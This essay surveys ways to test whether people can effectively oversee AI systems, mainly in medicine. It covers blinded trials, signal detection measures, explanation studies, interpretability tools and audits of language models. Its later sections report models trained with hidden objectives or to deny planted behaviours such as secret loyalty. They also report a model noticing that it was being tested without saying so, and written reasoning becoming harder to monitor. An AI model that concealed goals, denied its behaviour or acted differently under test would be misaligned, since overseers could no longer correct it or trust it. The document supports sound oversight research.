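Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, including many in medicine, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking this. An auditor can use a checklist that covers, for example, whether the system has a stop button and whether its overseers have had enough training. Researchers can also watch overseers at work and count the errors they detect, which takes far more resources. A steering interface could pass the checklist even if nobody had ever used it to find a spurious feature.

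### A blinded trial

Researchers can test whether reviewers detect faulty models by giving them a mixture of faulty and sound ones and counting which they reject. The researchers train the faulty models on images with a planted cue, such as a hospital tag, and the sound models on the same images with the tag equally common among ill and healthy patients. They can then use the spurious score from the 2022 blinded study to check that each model turned out as intended. The set should include several cues, because people who can spot a tag may still miss a cue that affects the whole image, such as brightness.

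The reviewers get no hint about the cues. Neither do the people who run the sessions, since they might give something away. Chance decides which of these each reviewer works with:

- the images, the model's outputs and an ordinary notebook for writing code
- the steering interface
- the steering interface with placebo explanations, like the ones Amarasinghe and colleagues showed to fraud analysts

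The placebos show whether any benefit comes from the explanations' content. Everyone should have equal time, because unequal times made the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues hard to interpret.

Reviewers decide whether to deploy each model, name anything they think is wrong with it, and give their confidence as a percentage. Naming the fault matters because someone who rejects a faulty model for the wrong reason will probably correct the wrong thing. Reviewers should also be able to send a model for further testing, which gives a measure of doubt that does not depend on a questionnaire. In a study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts reported more confidence with real explanations, but the share of orders they escalated did not change significantly.

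Researchers can then compare reviewers' stated confidence with their results using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In the earlier invented example, 21 of 100 reviewers repaired their model. If all 100 are 90% sure that they succeeded, the score is 0.21 × 0.01 + 0.79 × 0.81 = 0.64. If they all say 20%, the score is 0.21 × 0.64 + 0.79 × 0.04 = 0.17.

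Next, reviewers correct the models they rejected, look at the updated display and decide again. The researchers test every corrected model on scans in which the tag is unrelated to illness, and note whether the reviewer asked for such a test before approving the model. They also count the sound models that reviewers made worse. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on AI support, cites an experiment by Solomon in which people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its recommendations, accurate or not. To test reviewers for the same effect, researchers could secretly leave some models unchanged after the reviewer presses "retrain". A reviewer who then approves one of these models has not checked whether the correction worked.

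Researchers face a difficult choice about what share of the models in a trial should be faulty. A realistic trial would include few faulty models, but if only 10% are faulty, researchers need 1,000 reviews to collect 100 judgements of them. With equal numbers of faulty and sound models, they need only 200 reviews, although reviewers may start to expect defects. A reasonable compromise is to compare interfaces using equal numbers, then repeat the trial with the better interface and a realistic share of faulty models.

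### Catches, false alarms and d′

Suppose such a trial compares two interfaces, with these invented results.

| | Faulty models rejected (catches) | Sound models rejected (false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface A | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| Interface B | 70% | 37% | 0.86 |

Interface B's users catch more flawed models, but they also reject far more sound ones, so they may be more suspicious rather than better at telling models apart. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who look for errors in AI outputs. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well people detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report one given the same evidence.

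The theory assumes that each review leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. For sound models, the degrees of suspicion form a bell curve. For faulty models, they form another bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. The reviewer rejects a model if their suspicion exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer cannot tell faulty models from sound ones. The formula is

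d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, half the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. For the two interfaces,

A: d′ = z(0.50) − z(0.20) = 0 − (−0.842) = 0.84

B: d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.37) = 0.524 − (−0.332) = 0.86.

Interface B makes people more suspicious but hardly any better at telling faulty models from sound ones. If the hospital told users of interface A to reject models on weaker evidence until they caught 70% of the faulty ones, they would also reject about 38% of the sound ones, almost the same share as with interface B.

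Making reviewers more suspicious may still be worthwhile. Among 100 models of which 10 are faulty, users of interface A would catch 5 and reject 18 sound models, while users of interface B would catch 7 and reject about 33. Interface B's two extra catches would come with about 15 extra false alarms, which is justified only if deploying a faulty model does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes a similar point about people advised by an AI system that is more accurate than they are. Accepting most of its advice can improve their results even when they are poor at telling good advice from bad. But a hospital can tell its reviewers to reject models more readily, so it doesn't need to buy an interface for that.

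A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the explanations did not help them catch errors.

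Small trials give very uncertain values of d′. If 100 people each judge one faulty and one sound model with interface A, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.37. With only ten reviewers, all of them might reject the faulty model, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the standard correction of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. Ten catches out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

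### Committing to a judgement first

Making people think before they see the model's answer might raise d′. Designs that do this are called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system offered suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient.

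| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people with no AI help did much better. Across all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly, so waiting 30 seconds may work as well as committing to an answer.

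By a rough calculation from these figures, forcing made people somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, rather than only more suspicious, though they remained poor at it. The overall scores in the table imply that, when the AI system was right, people picked the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its suggestion immediately and in about 67% with forcing. Forcing reduced agreement with wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points but agreement with right ones by only 5. If agreeing with a right suggestion counts as a catch and agreeing with a wrong one as a false alarm, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5.

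Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues then counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement. By this measure, when the AI system was wrong, forcing helped significantly only among people who enjoy demanding thinking.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, looked more closely at what people do after committing to an answer. Their 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's prediction, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. When the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.36. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the system alone was right 73% of the time.

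The form of the explanation mattered most to people with no experience of AI. Written explanations made them much more willing to switch to the system's answer, but they switched almost as often when it was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%).

Everyone in this analysis committed to an answer first, so the analysis cannot show whether doing so helped. Spillner and colleagues changed their research questions after finding that many participants were not reading the explanations. They had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those tested missed it. The researchers admit they hid it too well. But the AI system had agreed with the first choice of everyone who missed it, and across the study people spent only about half as long on their final decision when the system agreed with them.

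This is a problem for anyone who hopes to catch a shortcut this way. A model that relies on the hospital tag gives the same diagnosis as a good doctor on most scans, so a doctor who commits to a diagnosis first will usually find that it matches the model's and may barely look at the heatmap. Having reviewers mark the region the model should use before they see the heatmap might work better, because they could then compare the two. Neither experiment tested this.

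A later trial came closer to having people judge a whole model. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half of the participants gave their own classification before seeing the system's.

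The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and committing first did not help. On the last ten recordings, people who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer immediately. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. Participants' own first classifications stayed about as accurate, but their confidence in them fell faster than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the AI.

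The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and picture in the last ten recordings, so those results may partly reflect confusion. Still, these participants did not notice that a system was failing in front of them, and a spurious feature may be even harder to notice because a model that has one usually still gives right answers.

### Warnings, lists and records

An interface could also show reviewers evidence against the model, such as the best evidence that it uses something other than the lungs. The closest experiment tested warnings about manipulative chatbots. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a second AI system that reads a conversation and warns the user when the chatbot seems to be using a manipulative tactic such as flattery. The study divided 150 people into five groups. People warned during the conversation followed 53.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering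 them towards, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. In one task, half of the people without help chose a hotel that was both worse rated and more expensive than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who received warnings.

People who had to write a reply to each warning followed 63.0% of the recommendations. This rate did not differ significantly from that of either other group, so the extra effort brought no measurable benefit.

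The warnings changed what people did but didn't make them better at recognising manipulation. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A shopper may not need to know what was wrong with the advice, but a reviewer who feels uneasy about a model without identifying the tag can only reject the model, not correct it.

More general warnings can also change behaviour. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. In model review, a general warning might lower reviewers' opinions of sound models as well as faulty ones, so a trial would have to include both kinds.

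The same caution applies to giving reviewers a list of candidate spurious features. In the 2022 blinded study, the hint that led users of concept scores to reject the spurious model lowered their median rating of the sound model by just as much. The hint may therefore have made them judge every model more harshly, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to calculate d′ from.

Xing and colleagues recommend that every explanation also suggest an action, such as removing a feature associated with a group of errors. They based this proposal on gaps in the systems they surveyed and did not test it. A suggestion might lead reviewers to the tag, but it might also lead them to remove a useful medical feature or stop looking for anything else. A fair trial would therefore include some faulty models whose cue is missing from the list, and some sound models whose list contains only harmless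 features.

Steering records are also still a proposal. Xing and colleagues recommend that interfaces record people's steering decisions and show how each one changed the model. A useful entry would contain the change, the reason for it, what the reviewer expected to happen, and the results of the same tests before and after. If a reviewer wrote that cropping out the tags should let the model recognise ill patients at a hospital without tags, and the model still missed them all, the failure would be hard to overlook.

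Records could also help researchers. Xing and colleagues ask how to evaluate a display when people act on it outside the system, hours or days later. A record would link the display to the eventual change and preserve the failed attempts that published case studies leave out. But if a reviewer approved every change by looking at a heatmap, the record would contain only the reviewer's impressions.

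### Checks that do not depend on impressions

A reviewer who suspects that the model relies on the tag can add or erase it and count how many outputs change, as in the test with the copyright tag and the Ferrari. Editing an image can itself change the model's output, so the reviewer should also paste a blank patch of the same size onto the scans. If the patch changes as many outputs as the tag, the model may be reacting to the editing.

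Another check uses test data in which the tag no longer predicts illness. The invented hospital's 1,000 test scans include 25 of ill patients without a tag and 25 of healthy patients with one. The reviewer combines these 50 with 25 randomly chosen scans of tagged ill patients and 25 of untagged healthy ones, so that the tag is equally common among ill and healthy patients. The tag model scores 50% on this set, while a model that uses the lungs and is right 90% of the time should score about 90%. The margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points, so 100 scans are enough to distinguish the two models. The check requires no editing, but someone must have recorded which scans have tags.

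Both checks replace an opinion about a heatmap with a count that anyone can repeat, but someone must first suspect the cue. The earlier linear model with three cues (the tag, the image's brightness and a shadow on the lungs) shows what can go wrong. The table gives the share of its outputs that change when someone reverses only one cue.

| Training | Outputs that change with the tag | Outputs that change with brightness | Accuracy at the new hospital |
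|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Strong tag penalty | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Tag and brightness both removed | 0% | 0% | 80% |

After the tag penalty, the tag check gives a perfect result, but the model is no better at the new hospital because it now depends on brightness. Even a reviewer who had suspected brightness from the start would have ruled it out, because the tag outweighs everything else in the original model and reversing the brightness changes nothing. Reviewers therefore need to repeat all their earlier checks after every correction, which is a practical reason to keep a record of them.

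The last column shows the advantage of testing on scans from elsewhere. Reviewers can see that a score of 50% is no better than guessing even if they don't suspect brightness, though they can't tell the cause from the score. The test works because the new hospital's scanner makes every image dark. If the new hospital also scanned most of its ill patients in a ward with a brighter scanner, the corrected model could score 90% there and pass.

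Software can do some of the monitoring once a model is in use. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the overseer to possibly unfair outputs, and argues that this could help people judge when to rely on a system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers track changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients, since they can notice these more easily than a doctor treating one patient at a time. Someone still has to choose what the software tracks, and software that tracks only age, sex and diagnosis will not detect that a ward has replaced its scanner.

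## Interfaces for reviewing language models and AI agents

Suppose the hospital replaces its tag model with a language model that reads a patient's notes and writes a diagnosis with reasons. Most ill patients in the training data came through one ward, whose name appears at the top of their notes, and the model learns to diagnose illness from that name. The ward name is as simple a spurious feature as the tag, but it is harder to display.

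An image classifier gives one output per scan, so one heatmap can cover it. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text before it, so a 300-word diagnosis could have 300 heatmaps, many of them for words like "the". A doctor can also ask the model why it diagnosed pneumonia, but it might write a sensible paragraph about cough and fever that never mentions the ward, even if the ward influenced the diagnosis. When the model works as an agent, using tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision, it produces more text and actions than anyone can review.

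The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word "monitorability" for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

One older check still works: a reviewer who suspects the ward can delete its name from the notes and count how many diagnoses change.

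### Searching for a concept inside the model

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen et al., 2025) presents a steering interface for looking inside a language model. Its examples use Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. Each layer represents every piece of text as a list of 2,304 numbers, called activations. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because it may respond to several unrelated things.

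A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates this list into a longer one in which almost every entry is zero:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here *x* is the original list, *z* is a list of 16,384 entries called features, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from *z*. Training keeps *x̂* close to *x* while allowing only a few features to be active at once. This encourages each feature to respond to one thing, such as ducks or the colour yellow. These features are inside the model, unlike a spurious feature, which is a cue in the model's input.

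The user types a concept, such as "plant", and another language model suggests a more precise wording. The software compares the query with short descriptions of every feature, each written by a language model from the passages that activate that feature most strongly. It then ranks the layers by how many of the closest matches they contain. In the published example, the user picks the fourth layer and sees its features on a map, where those with similar descriptions are close together.

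Next, the user checks whether a feature's description is right. Feature 983 was described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". A chart compares how strongly each passage activates the feature with how well the passage fits the description. One passage, about a factory, activated the feature strongly but fitted the description badly. The feature therefore responds partly to the word "plant" itself, which the description does not mention. The user can also type new text and see how strongly the feature responds to each word. Another feature, which seemed to represent heroes, responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules.

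Finally, the user changes the feature's strength and watches the output. The software adds a multiple of the feature's direction, taken from *W_dec*, to the layer's activations:

new activations = activations + strength × direction.

The user gave the model the start of a sentence about entering the most beautiful garden in the world. A positive steering strength produced a continuation with more plants and botanical words, while a negative one shifted it towards the surroundings and the visitor's emotions.

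Steering a feature tests cause and effect, unlike a heatmap. But a feature that changes the output when amplified may matter little in ordinary use. Strongly amplifying a "ward names" feature, for example, might make any model write about wards. To test whether the model relies on the shortcut, the hospital would have to turn the feature down on many sets of notes and count how many diagnoses changed.

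As with other concept-based explanations, the user must name the concept. A reviewer who does not suspect the ward would have to find the right feature by chance on a map of thousands. The search compares the query with descriptions of the features, not with their behaviour, so it may miss a wrongly described feature.

Li and colleagues evaluated the system with 12 computer-science students who had done research on language models. After 20 minutes of training, the students had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated the system's parts, its workflow and its ease of use, with averages between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5. Li and colleagues do not report how many students found the right feature, and no comparison group used another tool. The study did not test whether the students could detect unwanted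 behaviour.

### When the explanation is an argument

Data scientists accepted charts that made no sense, even though the charts took some training to read. Written explanations take no training to read, and a language model can write a convincing one for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people spot wrong answers.

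The participants were high-school graduates recruited online, 25 for each of five conditions. They judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, all from DeepSeek R1, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

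One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes before its answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, either arguing that the answer was right or giving arguments both for and against it. The researchers define false trust as

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted.

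| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. They write in their introduction that both increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but in the table, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. People who saw a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers than that group, but also many more right ones.

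The sensitivity measure d′ separates these effects. Calculated from these acceptance rates, d′ was about 0.16 with no explanation, 0.44 with a one-sided argument, 0.54 with arguments for and against, and 0.57 with a trace. By this measure, traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as two-sided arguments did. But people who read traces accepted more answers of both kinds, so two-sided arguments are safer where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

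All of these values are low, and the comparisons are rough because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements. The difference between two rates has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, about twice the drop in accepted wrong answers with two-sided arguments (from 54.2% to 46.9%).

Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. This table gives false trust by their answer.

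| Shown with the answer | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.2% | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 33.3% | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 21.4% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| Argument for the answer | 33.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 28.6% | 35.7% | 45.9% |

People who knew the answer had the lowest false trust in every condition. Among those who could not solve the problem, false trust was almost the same with a one-sided argument as with no explanation. A doctor who can't diagnose the patient independently is in the same position when reading the model's argument for its diagnosis.

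False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. In this study, half of the answers were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, as with the tag model at its own hospital, and people had accepted answers at the same rates as the trace readers, false trust would have been below 4%. They would still have accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Low false trust in a model that is usually right is therefore weak evidence that its explanations help people catch errors.

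Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They rated one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for traces. But a different model had written those arguments after the answer was produced, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached it. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

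### A chance to revise the plan

Users can often ask an AI agent to try again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, with 30 online participants who judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a conventional search program that was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

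| Planner | Plans judged correctly (of 2) |
|---|---|
| Search program | 1.76 |
| Language model | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 |
| Language model with a chance to revise | 1.38 |

To revise a plan, participants chose one of two lines, and the model rewrote everything from there. They then accepted or rejected the new plan, which could still be wrong. They did slightly worse than with the plain language model, possibly because of overtrust, Chen and colleagues suggest. People may have assumed that the planner would correct itself and so checked the new plan less carefully.

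The difference was not significant (p = 0.285), so revision may have had no effect on accuracy. Participants' trust in this planner rose from 4.12 to 4.45 out of 7 after they revised the plan, but the rise was not significant either. The suggestion is still worth testing because it resembles what happened in the email experiment, where people expected their feedback to have fixed the classifier before they saw any result. Participants also had to check a new plan after reading the old one, which some may have found tiring.

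The gain from explanations was significant (p = 0.020), but the explanations stated whether the plan was right and, if not, which step had failed. Participants read them before judging the plan, so anyone who believed them could get full marks. An agent that has not detected its own mistake cannot give such an explanation.

### Overseeing an automated scientist

The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) is a group of AI agents that produces whole research papers, from idea to manuscript. It started on 12 February 2026, ran for more than 417 hours and wrote over 166 papers. In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) present a visual interface to help scientists decide which of these papers to read, and apply it to the first 103.

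The interface combines the papers with written reviews and scores from PaperReview.ai, an automated reviewing service. A scientist begins with a chart of the scores, 75.7% of which lie between 5 and 6. The scientist then opens a network of common criticisms to see which ones tend to occur together. The network uses criticisms that a language model extracted from the reviews and that people checked and sorted into categories. Other charts show how criticisms and research topics changed over time and how scores differ between fields.

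The last display plots each paper's novelty against its "impact", and papers that rate highly on both are candidates for expert review. Impact is just the automated review score. Novelty is the average of 1 ÷ frequency over a paper's keywords. If three keywords appear in 1, 2 and 50 papers, the score is

(1 + 0.5 + 0.02) ÷ 3 = 0.51.

If all three appear in 50 papers, it is 0.02. An unusual name for a familiar idea can therefore make a paper look original.

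Pal and Mueller found that weak comparisons, missing related work and poor statistical checks were more common in low-scoring papers. They infer that methodological rigour separates better papers from worse ones more than novelty does. But the criticisms and scores come from the same automated reviews, so some agreement between them is expected.

The larger risk is that the automated reviewer determines what people look at. Suppose FARS accidentally trains a model on the test data, which makes the results look excellent, and the reviewer misses the mistake and gives the paper a high score. If the paper is also novel, the map recommends it to an expert. Otherwise, it is grouped with the papers that Pal and Mueller describe as well executed but incremental. They also suggest giving borderline papers more attention than the rest, which would make an expert less likely to open this paper.

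Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and errors in the reviews may compound, and they want the scores to support expert judgement, not replace it. They say domain experts have not yet formally evaluated the interface. The interface currently helps people inspect FARS but not steer it, although they hope later versions will help improve such systems.

A trial could use random selection as its baseline. If 10 of the 103 papers contain a serious hidden mistake and an expert has time to read 20, a random selection would include about two of the ten. Experts who use the interface to choose what to read should find more.

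### Blinded audits of whole models

Researchers have also planted defects in language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden objective. The model favoured whatever would score well with reward models, the programs that grade outputs during training, even where their grading was flawed.

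Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the objective. This suggests that this access helped, but with one model and four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

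In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a much larger scale by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model. They trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

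| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, in many versions | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus simulated user messages, in many versions | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus openings that the model's answer must follow, in many versions | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries of 50 test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

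The three best tools work from outside the model. In each, a helper model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, so the variety of the prompts seems to have mattered more than the technique.

Tools that read or change the model's internal activity were sometimes useful, mainly on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had been trained less strongly not to confess to it. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. This result is discouraging for interfaces like ConceptViz but not conclusive, because the agent received features computed from 50 general prompts, whereas a person using ConceptViz can choose the text and follow up a suspicion.

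The summaries had mixed effects. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it found a planted behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. The summaries came from conversations built around a narrow range of scenarios, many of them about sabotage. People who oversee an agent through summaries face the same difficulty, because the choice of what to summarise makes some problems easier to notice than others.

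Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that revealed good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent. The agent used some tools too little, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or guessed wrong despite having the evidence.

The benchmark does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. Liu and Yang (2026) did measure them in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, which used a language model to audit ordinary medical models. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some contained an implausible jump at, say, a certain age. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32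 models three times. It could request predictions but not see inside the models, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed copies (96%). But over all 96 audits it also reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, about 11 per audit, and 60% of them failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures described something present in the model but too small to count. About 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all.

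A human reviewer who received these reports unchecked would have to find one real flaw in a long list. Software can do most of the sorting, since each report names a group, a risk factor or a cut-off that a program can test. Liu and Yang wrote a script to do this, and it found all 24 flaws, but they knew what kinds of flaw to expect.

The auditor was less reliable at identifying real patterns. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Checking the relationships against the training data beforehand raised the share to 33%. Neither check would rule out a shortcut like the hospital tag.

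These results show that an AI auditor can find planted flaws without a human looking at any charts. However, Liu and Yang added these flaws to finished models, so they were not shortcuts that the models had learned from biased data. The auditor might well flag a column called "hospital tag", but it would have more trouble detecting a shortcut based on a plausible medical variable.

### Translating internal activity into text

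A newer kind of tool doesn't need a list of concepts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. A reviewer of the model at the invented hospital might read that the patient came from the emergency ward and is probably ill, without having searched for wards.

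Training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or clarity. A description could be partly wrong and still help the other copy with reconstruction, if both copies have learned to use certain phrases in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions still became more informative during training.

The researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with independent methods, a sensible precaution because readable descriptions can be convincing even when they are wrong. In a separate automated test on a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than agents without it. They could succeed even without the model's training data, whereas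 the three successful teams in the 2025 audit all had access to training data.

Anthropic has since given this work more priority. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

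Lindsey says that translating a model's internal activity into text is a tractable approach, and that Anthropic already bases monitors for its deployed models on such tools. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so reviewers should test what a translation suggests before relying on it.

### The duty to watch for automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires that the people who read these displays to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

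The duty addresses a real problem, but knowing about automation bias does not tell a reviewer which output is wrong. A doctor who knows about the bias could read the language model's diagnosis with suspicion and still see nothing wrong in a sensible paragraph about cough and fever.
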